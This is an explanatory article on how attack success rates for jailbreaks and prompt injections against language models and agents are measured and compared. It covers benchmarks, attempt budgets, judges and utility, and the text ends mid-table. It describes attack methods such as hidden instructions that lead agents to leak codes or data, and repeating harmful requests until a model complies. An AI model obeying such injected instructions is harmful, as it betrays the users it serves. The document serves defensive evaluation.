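# Reporting AI security results against published benchmark figures

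## What a security benchmark figure says

A security benchmark for an AI system consists of a list of attack goals (things an attacker might want the system to do), software that tries to achieve them, and a procedure for deciding whether each goal was met. The result is usually an attack success rate, which is the share of goals that the procedure counts as met. A lower rate is better for the defender. Developers quote the rate to show that a safeguard works, and they often compare it with a rate someone else has published for another system on the same benchmark.

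Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of attack on language models, and each has its own benchmarks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, so the attacker is the user. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while doing a task for someone else, so the user is the victim. Injections matter most for agents, which are language models that can call tools to send messages, move money or change files.

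### From a list of goals to a rate

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image. Each describes a goal, one thing the attacker tries to make the system do. To write them, the researchers started from the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies and filtered out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons.

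A HarmBench run has three steps. An attack method turns each goal into one or more test inputs, the target model responds, and a judge marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. One try at a goal, yielding one response, is called an attempt. A judge may be a person, a rule or another model. For most goals, HarmBench's judge is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the job. For the 100 goals that ask for copyrighted text, it is a program that checks whether the protected text appears in the response. For all other goals, a response counts as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker wanted, even if the result is unusable, such as malicious code that doesn't work. The researchers chose this rule to measure the strength of a model's safeguards separately from its general competence.

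With one attempt per goal, the attack success rate is the number of goals met divided by the number tested. With several attempts, researchers must also decide how to combine them. A common rule counts a goal as met if the judge marks any of its responses as a success, so the result is a share of goals, not of responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule as a formula.

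The harness is the code and settings that run all this. Two of its settings are easy to overlook. Sampling temperature controls how much a model's output varies between runs on the same input. HarmBench uses greedy decoding, equivalent to temperature 0, in which the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The output-length limit is the maximum number of tokens the model may produce, which HarmBench sets at 512. Mazeika and colleagues fixed such details because they had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, which overlapped too little for anyone to rank the attacks.

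Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) chose different settings for *JailbreakBench*: 100 harmful goals, another judge and a default limit of 150 tokens. When they ran GCG, a well-known automated attack, it succeeded somewhat less often than earlier papers had reported. They attributed this mainly to harder goals and a more cautious judge, neither of which is an improvement in the models.

### Attacks hidden in an agent's data

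*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the corresponding test for agents. It simulates four settings (an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank) and fills them with dummy data. A user task is a legitimate instruction, such as summarising the appointments on a given day. An injection task is what the attacker wants the agent to do, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address. The harness places the attacker's text where the agent will come across it during the user task.

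Each pairing of a user task with an injection task from the same setting makes one security case, and each case counts as a goal. The original release had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which gave 629 cases. An attempt here is a complete agent run, which may include many tool calls. The judge is ordinary code that checks the simulated world after the run, for example to see whether money left an account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

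The overall rate averages over goals of very unequal difficulty. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel goal never succeeded. That goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information. The agent often did only one of the two, which scored as a failure for the attacker. Removing a few Slack cases or adding a few two-part goals would lower the overall rate with no change to the agent.

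AgentDojo also reports utility, the share of legitimate work that the agent completes, with and without an attack. An agent that did nothing would resist every injection, so a low attack success rate means little without a utility figure. One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, a detector that stops the agent when it suspects an injection, raised so many false alarms that utility dropped sharply. JailbreakBench pairs its harmful requests with 100 harmless ones to guard against the same problem in chat models.

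### One benchmark name, several tests

AgentDojo is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for instance, covers 13 models on all four AgentDojo settings. But the benchmark has grown to 949 cases in version 1.2.1, according to *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections. All the growth is in the office suite, which went from 240 cases to 560 and now makes up well over half the total.

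Researchers also run only parts of AgentDojo. *SecPO* (2026) uses the same version and runs static attacks, which are fixed before the defence is tested, on every task. It runs adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, on 80 selected cases, none of them from the banking suite. One practical reason is that an adaptive attack can need many complete agent runs per case. Two rates from one paper can therefore cover different lists of goals, even though both are honestly labelled "AgentDojo".

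Progent, a defence that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy of permitted actions, has produced different results on the same benchmark. Its developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) reran it with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs. They work for a security vendor, LaunchSafe, and call their result one small-scale data point. Both results suggest that Progent helps, but someone whose new defence scores 3% could claim to beat it by citing only the 4.2% figure, even though 3% is worse than the 1.0% Progent's developers reported.

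### Three kinds of statement

The claim "Our system scored 4%, theirs scored 22%, so ours is more secure" combines statements that need different evidence. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at Microsoft, gives the clearest account of the differences.

"This run gave 4%" describes the verdicts the judge returned on the goals tested, under the settings used. It is true if the developer counted correctly.

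"The underlying rate is lower" is an inference about how the model would tend to respond to all goals of the kind tested, based on the responses it gave to the goals in the test. Statisticians call the underlying rate the estimand, and the measured rate is an estimate of it.

"This system is more secure" is an evaluative statement, justified only if the inference holds and the estimand is a reasonable stand-in for security. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a researcher who defines an undesirable response as one containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, and anyone could accurately measure the rate of such responses, but that rate would have no bearing on safety.

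The main example is a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial. To infer that the treatment would help other patients, the researchers need a large enough sample and a statistical test. To call it the better treatment, they would also have to consider side effects and perhaps cost.

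Suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. Everyone alive at three years was also alive at two, so the two-year figure for any group of patients is at least as high as the three-year figure. The new treatment could therefore look better even if it were no more effective. Enrolling more patients would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong difference more precise. Chouldechova and colleagues find that comparisons of attack success rates often have the same flaw, for example when one rate allows a single attempt per goal and the other allows hundreds.

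### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give a condition in two parts. If a comparison meets both, the two rates can be meaningfully compared.

The first part is conceptual coherence: the two estimands must be quantities whose comparison bears on the claim. To check this, a reader has to know what each estimand is, and that depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, the estimand is

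$$\alpha = \Pr_{g \sim D}\big[\,s(L(g), g) = 1\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the whole population of goals that the claim is about, $L(g)$ is the system's response when the attacker pursues goal $g$ under the stated conditions, and $s$ is the true standard of success, which equals 1 when the system should not have given that response. If the attacker gets ten attempts per goal, or may study the defence first, $\alpha$ becomes a different quantity, just as two-year survival is a different quantity from three-year survival.

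Measurement validity is the other part: each rate must measure its own estimand well. What the harness computes is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(g_i), g_i)$$

A security benchmark uses a finite list of goals $g_1, \dots, g_n$ in place of the population $D$ and a judge $J$ in place of the true standard $s$, and either substitution can introduce error.

A benchmark's list of harmful requests is flawed if some of the requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. They compared the ten requests in the political activities category with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Complying with one would have clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two did not violate it under any reasonable reading. A high compliance rate on such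 a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, and a defence that lowers the rate may only be making the model refuse more ordinary questions.

The judge gives wrong results when it misreads responses or applies a different definition of success from the one in the claim. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that commonly used judges define a successful jailbreak in different ways.

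Chouldechova and colleagues argue that following the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on data that happens to include the benchmark, the test is the same as before but no longer measures the same thing. A valid comparison can also require different procedures. For example, someone comparing toxic speech in English and in French needs one definition of toxicity but two different tests.

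Test conditions matter when someone uses attack success rates to rank systems. A tester who only wants to know whether a system can be broken needs just one successful attack, whatever the conditions were.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to an AI system and tests this defended system on a public benchmark with 300 goals. The attacker meets 12 of them, an attack success rate of 4.0%. The developer then finds a published baseline, a figure that another team has reported for another system on the same 300 goals. In that test, an attacker met 66 goals, or 22.0%.

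| | Defended system | Published baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Goals met | 12 of 300 | 66 of 300 |
| Attack success rate | 4.0% | 22.0% |
| Attempts per goal | 1 | up to 10 |
| Sampling temperature | 0 | 1.0 |
| Output-length limit | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Attacker | static | adaptive |
| Judge | the developer's own | the benchmark's |

Both descriptive statements are true. The gap is also unlikely to be an accident of which goals were on the list. If the 300 goals were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% Wilson confidence interval would be about 2.3% to 6.9% for the defended system and 17.7% to 27.0% for the baseline. These intervals are far apart, so a reviewer who checked only for statistical significance would accept the claim.

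But the confidence intervals don't account for differences in test conditions, and five of those conditions changed along with the system. The 4.0% figure estimates how often a fixed attack succeeds on its only attempt, by the developer's standard of success. The 22.0% figure estimates how often an attacker who can adjust to the defence succeeds at least once in ten attempts, by the benchmark's standard. By themselves, these figures don't support the claim the developer would like to make, that the defended system outperforms the published one.

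## Checking how attempts and successes are counted

In the invented comparison, the attacker got one attempt at each goal against the defended system and up to ten against the published one. Extra attempts can only add to the number of goals met, so the published success rate could be higher even if the two systems were equally hard to attack.

### How fast extra attempts add up

The one-shot rate is the attack success rate when each goal gets a single attempt. The within-K rate, also called Top-1, best-of-K or ASR@K in papers, is the share of goals that the attacker meets at least once in K attempts.

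Suppose that each attempt at a particular goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the attacker meets the goal at least once with probability

$$w_K(p) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

| Chance per attempt | Within 10 | Within 50 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 4% | 33.5% | 87.0% | 98.3% |
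| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

While $Kp$ is well below 1, ten times the attempts give nearly ten times the rate. The rate then levels off because it can't go above 100%.

Many harnesses stop attempting a goal after the first success. Easy goals then get fewer attempts than hard ones, which changes the share of attempts that succeed. The within-K rate stays the same, since one success is enough for a goal to count as met.

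### What a one-shot rate implies for ten attempts

The formula is for a single goal. A benchmark's one-shot rate, $m$, is an average over goals that may differ a great deal in difficulty, and the within-K rate depends on how they differ. Here are four ways in which the 300 goals in the invented comparison could produce the same one-shot rate of 4.0%:

| Chance per attempt against the defended system | One-shot rate | Within-10 rate |
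|---|---|---|
| 100% for 12 goals, 0% for the rest | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 20% for 60 goals, 0% for the rest | 4.0% | 17.9% |
| 10% for 120 goals, 0% for the rest | 4.0% | 26.1% |
| 4% for all 300 goals | 4.0% | 33.5% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. The within-10 rate can't be lower than the one-shot rate, because further attempts don't undo a success. It is highest when all goals are equally hard, because the curve $1-(1-p)^K$ bends downwards: raising $p$ from 0% to 10% adds far more than raising it from 50% to 60%. For a curve of this shape, the average of the values is never above the value at the average (Jensen's inequality). So the within-K rate, $W_K$, satisfies

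$$m \;\le\; W_K \;\le\; 1-(1-m)^K$$

The attack success rate against the defended system within ten attempts could therefore be anywhere from 4.0% to 33.5%, a range that includes the published 22.0%. The defended system does better than the published one if the goals are as in the second row, and worse if they are as in the third. The developer's one-shot test doesn't show which case applies, so the two systems can't be ranked.

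Working backwards from the baseline gives the same answer, because a within-10 rate of 22.0% is compatible with any one-shot rate from 2.5% to 22.0%, which includes 4.0%.

A developer can sometimes rank two systems even if the attacker had more attempts against one than the other. If the attacker had met 7 of the 300 goals instead of 12, the upper limit would have been 21.0%, and the defended system would have ranked higher whatever the mix of goals. A developer can also compare the new system's within-10 rate with the old system's one-shot rate. If the new system's rate is still lower, the result is stronger because the attacker had more attempts against it.

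These limits ignore sampling error. The 95% interval for 12 successes in 300 has an upper end of 6.9%, and a true one-shot rate of 6.9% would allow a within-10 rate of up to about 51%.

They also assume independent attempts with a fixed chance of success on each goal. If the attacker repeats one fixed attack and the model gives the same answer every time, as it should at temperature 0, ten attempts achieve no more than one. If the attacker uses ten different attacks, each with a 4.0% success rate, the upper limit rises to 40.0%, which is reached when no two attacks succeed on the same goal. An attacker who learns from each failure may improve, in which case the one-shot rate sets no upper limit.

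The judge's false alarms also add up. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless responses as successes, and each goal had ten harmless responses, it would wrongly count nearly 10% of goals as met.

Measured attack success rates tend to rise more slowly over repeated attempts than the equal-difficulty formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* gives results for an older Anthropic model on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. The attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the goals were equally hard and the attempts independent, 4.7% would become 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. The formula is close at ten attempts and far too high at 100, presumably because some goals were much harder than others or because later attempts resembled earlier ones. VentureBeat reports a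 similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, where the rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, and neither curve could have been worked out from the one-attempt rate alone.

### Published comparisons with unequal budgets

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a well-known 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. The paper introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak method that varies the settings a model uses to choose its next token. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

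Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge to assess. GCG ran 500 steps of optimisation and sampled one response at the end. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but its success rate of 0.89 against GCG's 0.31 doesn't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG would also get 392 chances, using the candidates it produces during optimisation.

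The experiment was also repeated with 49 responses under each setting, to measure both the one-shot success rate and the rate of at least one success in 49 responses. The one-shot rate stayed at about 20% for most settings, while the second rate varied much more and rose with temperature. Most of the apparent gain from changing the settings therefore came from counting the best of many responses.

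Counting an attack as successful if any of many attempts works can make a plain request look like a strong attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each method about 50 attempts per goal but sending each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 published requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original comparison reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

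The judges in the two studies were not identical, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many of the requests in this set weren't harmful, which makes 83% a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. Even so, a jailbreak with 50 attempts needs to beat plain repetition with 50 attempts before anyone credits its technique. A developer who has tested a defence against one attempt by a sophisticated attack may never have tested it against the simpler method of repeating the request.

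Nguyen and colleagues tried plain repetition at an ordinary temperature, 0.8, with 50 harmful requests and Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none of the 50 succeeded. With 100 responses per request, 25 of the 50 succeeded at least once, according to a judge that scored the content of the answers. (Two other judges put the share at 80% and 100%, and an informal reading by one of the researchers put it at about 42%.)

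The same system can have an attack success rate of 0% with one attempt per request and 50% with up to 100 attempts. If all the requests were equally hard, a 0.7% chance of success per attempt would be enough to reach 50% within 100 attempts. At that rate, a test that makes one attempt at each of 50 requests would record no successes about 71% of the time. So a developer who reports "0 of 50" from a one-shot test hasn't shown that the system would withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

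Budgets can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model, using the same 50 requests:

| | DeepInception | Rewriting | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 32% (1 response) | 64% (5 searches, up to 25 responses) | Rewriting, by 32 points |
| Revised budgets | 66% (5 responses) | 16% (1 search, up to 5 responses) | DeepInception, by 50 points |

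DeepInception's gain is about what the formula predicts. With a one-shot rate of 32%, the success rate within five attempts could be anywhere from 32% to 85%, and 66% is well within that range. Rewriting's result is harder to interpret because the method revises each request based on earlier responses. Cutting it from five searches to one removed starting points as well as attempts, and Nguyen and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. They also didn't repeat the full experiment, so the exact size of the swing is uncertain. The revised budgets match only the number of responses from the target model, and Rewriting still uses more computation because it makes additional calls to revise and check its requests.

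### Attempts that repeat an attack and attempts that vary it

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, gives rates for several attempt budgets side by side. They come from an indirect prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI testing institutes, Anthropic and other developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Everyone can therefore compare models at the same budget:

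| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 if all goals were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The first two columns of figures are Anthropic's, and the last applies the formula to the one-attempt rates. Comparing Opus 5's one-attempt rate of 0.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-attempt rate of 20.0% would give a hundredfold difference, but the difference in the card is tenfold when both models get 15 attempts. At one attempt it is roughly fifteenfold, though 0.2% is too rounded to give a precise ratio.

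Anthropic also points out that attacks succeeded more often with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1%) than with 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). The comparison is sound despite the unequal budgets, because the extra attempts were against Opus 5, which still had the lower attack success rate.

The card's account of the benchmark doesn't make clear whether the 15 attempts repeat one attack or use 15 different ones. It describes the rate as the probability that an attacker "finds a successful attack" after a given number of attempts, which suggests different attacks but doesn't confirm it. The figures are consistent with both readings. One scenario out of 28 is 3.6%, so 2.0% must be some kind of average rather than the share of scenarios broken in a single round of testing. That average could be over repeated runs of each attack or over random selections from the pool.

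Repeating one attack measures how consistently the model resists it, while trying 15 different attacks measures how many weaknesses an attacker with a varied collection can find. A developer comparing a new system with the 2.0% figure would have to find out which Anthropic did.

The success rate also depends on which attacks are used. Gray Swan's benchmark builds on a public competition in which participants made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The overall success rate was about 3%, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The benchmark's 1,130 attacks are stronger than a typical attempt because they were chosen from those that worked well across several models. Anthropic warns that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable with the rest, because participants had developed attacks against that model in the competition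 that supplied the attacks.

A large number of successful attacks can also contain little variety. In *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents to resist prompt injection, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained the model to resist each collection and tested it with three attacks not used in the training.

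Training on PISmith's injections, the larger collection, produced a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's. The most successful of the three attacks worked on 19 of 40 test cases against the defence trained on PISmith's injections, and on 11 of 40 against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in three of the four set-ups that the researchers tried. They think this is partly because both tools kept rewording a few strategies. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* advises buyers to ask vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered, since a total of successful attacks mostly reflects how active the testers were.

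Those 19 cases also show that researchers can combine results from several attacks in more than one way. He and colleagues calculated a separate rate for each of the three attacks and reported the highest. They could instead have counted every case in which any of the three succeeded, which would have given a figure at least as high. If three attacks each succeed on a different 10% of goals, the highest single rate is 10%, but at least one attack succeeds on 30% of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the name "Top-1" for both quantities, so a reader has to look for the formula or the code to tell which one a paper reports.

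### A share of attempts or a share of goals

Some published rates have attempts in the denominator, and others have goals. Anthropic gives both for a test with Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts at each scenario. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards:

| Setting | Share of attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
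|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

The two settings look equally safe when compared by attempts, but coding looks more than four times as risky when they are compared by scenarios. The successes in computer use all fell in one scenario, while those in coding were spread over 13. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few computer-use scenarios that a second broken one would double the computer-use rate to 14.3%. Still, the table shows that an average over attempts can hide how widely successes are spread across scenarios, even when the model, the attack tool and the number of attempts per scenario are the same.

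The choice of denominator can also change whether a safeguard appears to help. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on the coding scenarios with and without probes, which inspect incoming data for injected instructions. With the probes on, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small and may be noise, but a vendor that chose the denominator after seeing the results could still report whichever figure improved.

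Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders, as results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models show. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own indirect injection tests, an average of 3.77% of attempts succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, making Sol the weakest of the three. In Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, making Sol the strongest.

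The attacks and scenarios also differed, so the reversal can't be attributed to the denominator alone. If a developer's system scored 4% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, it would look slightly worse than Sol by OpenAI's figure of 3.77%, but five times better by Anthropic's figure of 20.0%. Only the comparison with Anthropic's figure uses the same benchmark and the same attempt budget.

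### Which goals were in the test

He and colleagues tested their finished defence, also called PIPETTE, on AgentDojo with five static attacks and two automated searches. They ran the static attacks on 420 cases, 105 from each of the four settings. Each search revises an injection after every failure, with up to about 250 attempts per case. Running both searches on all 420 cases could have taken 209,160 agent runs for each defence, so they chose 40 cases.

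They chose them because a static attack had already succeeded on each one against an undefended Qwen3-4B. These were the results for the three models that went through both tests:

| Model | Defended: average of five static attacks, 420 cases | Defended: stronger search, 40 selected cases | Undefended: stronger search, same 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43% | 2.5% (1 case) | 17.5% |
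| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.48% | 5.0% (2 cases) | 70.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.24% | 10.0% (4 cases) | 92.5% |

The paper's figures of "under 0.5% on standard attacks" and "up to 10% under adaptive attack" come from different models, though a summary might put them side by side. GPT-OSS-20B, the model with the 10% rate, had a static rate of 2.24%. The fair comparison for that model is 2.24% with 10.0%, but the cases, the number of attempts and the type of attacker also changed between the two tests.

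The static figure is also an average over five attacks, so it is closer to a one-shot success rate than to the rate of success within five attempts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the five attacks had success rates from 0.48% to 4.05%, which add up to 11.2% and average 2.24%. At least one of them could have succeeded in anywhere from about 4% to 11% of cases, depending on how much their successes overlapped. Part of the rise from 2.24% to 10.0% may therefore come from the change in counting.

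He and colleagues describe the 40-case result as a stress test and say that it doesn't estimate the rate over all 420 cases. The result is good evidence about whether the defence holds where an undefended model is known to fail. Comparing the 10.0% with another team's rate for the whole benchmark would be unfair, because the selection of cases would make PIPETTE look worse. Conversely, a developer who tests only cases that earlier models usually resisted will get a low rate from almost any system.

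A case that is weak for one model may not be weak for another. The 40 cases had all failed on Qwen3-4B, yet the stronger search broke only 17.5% of them on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, against 92.5% on an undefended GPT-OSS-20B. Comparing the defended Llama model (2.5%) with the defended GPT-OSS model (10.0%) would mostly show a difference that existed before any defence was added. He and colleagues therefore compare each defended model only with other versions of the same model.

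With 40 cases, each success moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the 2.5% and 5.0% in the table differ by one case.

The 420-case sample takes the same number of cases from each setting, whereas office tasks make up well over half the cases in recent versions of AgentDojo. A defence that does unusually well or badly on office tasks would therefore score differently on the sample than on the full benchmark, even with the same attack and one attempt per case.

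### What the attack success rate leaves out

AgentDojo measures utility both without an attack (benign utility) and with one (utility under attack). An agent can do well on one and badly on the other, as some of the defences in He and colleagues' study did. These are their results for Qwen3-4B under one of the static attacks, ChatInject:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
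|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 33.81% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard is a filter that looks for injections in incoming data. It had the lowest attack success rate in the table, with one success in 420 cases. But the agent finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks, about half the share it finished with no defence. When the filter flags a document, the agent loses the whole document, including whatever the user needed from it, so an attacker can disrupt the agent's work even when the filter catches the injection.

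Benign utility does not reveal the problem, because PromptGuard's is slightly higher than the undefended agent's. A developer who reported only the attack success rate and benign utility could present the filter as nearly perfect. The filter was also less effective against some attacks other than ChatInject, and the average attack success rate across the five static attacks was 10.29%.

CaMeL, which plans the agent's tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted data, also had a lower attack success rate than PIPETTE under ChatInject (0.95% versus 1.43%), but it completed far fewer tasks under attack (33.81% versus 58.10%). Which one a buyer should prefer depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. For an agent that can move large sums of money, the lower attack success rate may justify leaving many more tasks unfinished. But over 420 cases, CaMeL allowed only two fewer successful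 attacks than PIPETTE and completed about 100 fewer tasks.

High utility under attack can also be misleading, because an agent may complete the user's task and carry out the attacker's instruction in the same run. On Qwen3.6-27B, under the stronger search, a model trained with the SecOPD method completed 92.5% of user tasks, with an attack success rate of 30.0%. PIPETTE's model completed 90.0%, with an attack success rate of 5.0%.

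What a user wants is a run in which the agent does the job and ignores the attacker. He and colleagues reward exactly that combination during training but report the two rates separately. If $U$ is utility under attack and $A$ is the attack success rate on the same runs, the share of runs with both good outcomes, $S$, satisfies

$$\max(0,\,U - A) \;\le\; S \;\le\; \min(U,\; 1 - A)$$

This gives a combined share between 62.5% and 70.0% for SecOPD and between 85.0% and 90.0% for PIPETTE. The ranges don't overlap, so PIPETTE did better on these 40 cases despite its lower utility figure. A harness that records both outcomes for every run can report the exact combined share instead of a range.

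## Checking who decides that an attack succeeded

In the invented comparison, the developer scored the defended system with their own judge, while the published baseline used the benchmark's judge. Two judges can disagree about the same response, so some or all of the gap between 4.0% and 22.0% could come from the difference in judges.

### What each kind of judge counts as a success

| Judge | What counts as a success | Typical mistake |
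|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | The response contains none of the phrases on a list of common refusals | Counting nonsense as a success |
| Trained classifier | The response scores above a threshold set for the classifier | Misreading responses unlike its training examples |
| Language model with a written rubric | The response meets the written criteria | Crediting answers that only look helpful |
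| Human reader | The reader thinks the response gives the attacker what they wanted | Inconsistency between readers |
| Outcome check, for agents | The forbidden action took place | Ignoring attacks that got halfway |

Early jailbreak studies often relied on phrase matching, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase. This takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it can wrongly count gibberish as a success and a reply that apologises before complying as a failure.

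A classifier's training determines what it detects. HarmBench's classifier was trained to detect whether a response is an instance of a described behaviour. A content-moderation filter detects toxic language, so it can miss a dangerous answer written in neutral terms and flag an insult that doesn't answer the request.

Judges that use a language model also differ in how much they require of an answer before counting an attack as successful. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, JailbreakRadar can accept an incomplete or fictionalised answer, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete one. A developer who switched from JailbreakRadar to JailMeter could report a lower attack success rate without changing the system.

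Researchers usually check automated judges against human verdicts, but people also disagree with each other. In one dataset, three readers labelled each of 400 responses as failed, partial or successful. Their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

An outcome check, like the code that AgentDojo runs after each run, doesn't have to interpret prose, but its definition of success may still differ from the one in the claim. If a defence blocks a payment at the last step, the attack counts as a failure when the check looks at the account balance, but as a success when it looks at whether the agent tried to pay.

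### Scoring with a rubric

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, published a rubric that later studies still use. A language model reads the request and the response and answers three questions. Did the response refuse ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0)? How specific was it, from 1 to 5 ($s$)? How convincing was it, from 1 to 5 ($c$)? The harness rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, averages them, and sets the score to zero if the model refused:

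$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s-1}{4}+\frac{c-1}{4}\right) = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A response with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. A response that doesn't refuse but is as vague and unconvincing as possible gets two ratings of 1 and scores 0, the same as a refusal.

To turn scores into an attack success rate, researchers must choose a threshold. If a success needs a score above 0.5, a response with ratings of 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and doesn't count. Some papers instead report the average score. If four responses out of ten score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.4 and the success rate is 40%. If all ten score 0.4, the average is the same but the success rate is 0%. A developer therefore can't directly compare a thresholded rate with someone else's average score, even if both used StrongREJECT.

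Souly and colleagues checked several judges against paid readers' ratings of 1,361 responses from four models under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated success by an average of 0.48, while OpenAI's moderation filter understated it by 0.16. The HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric were within about 0.01 of the readers' ratings on average.

Phrase matching also ranked the jailbreaks badly. Its ranking for GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the readers' ranking, so it tended to put the more useful jailbreaks lower. Souly and colleagues attribute this to the fact that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. They tested this on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, because a jailbreak could affect only the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to reduce that quality the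 most.

### Three judges, three rankings

Nguyen and colleagues compared judges by testing eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests for each model. They scored the results in three ways: by phrase matching, with a trained classifier, and with the model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. These are the success rates for three of the attacks, over all 150 combinations of request and model, and the average for all eight:

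| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
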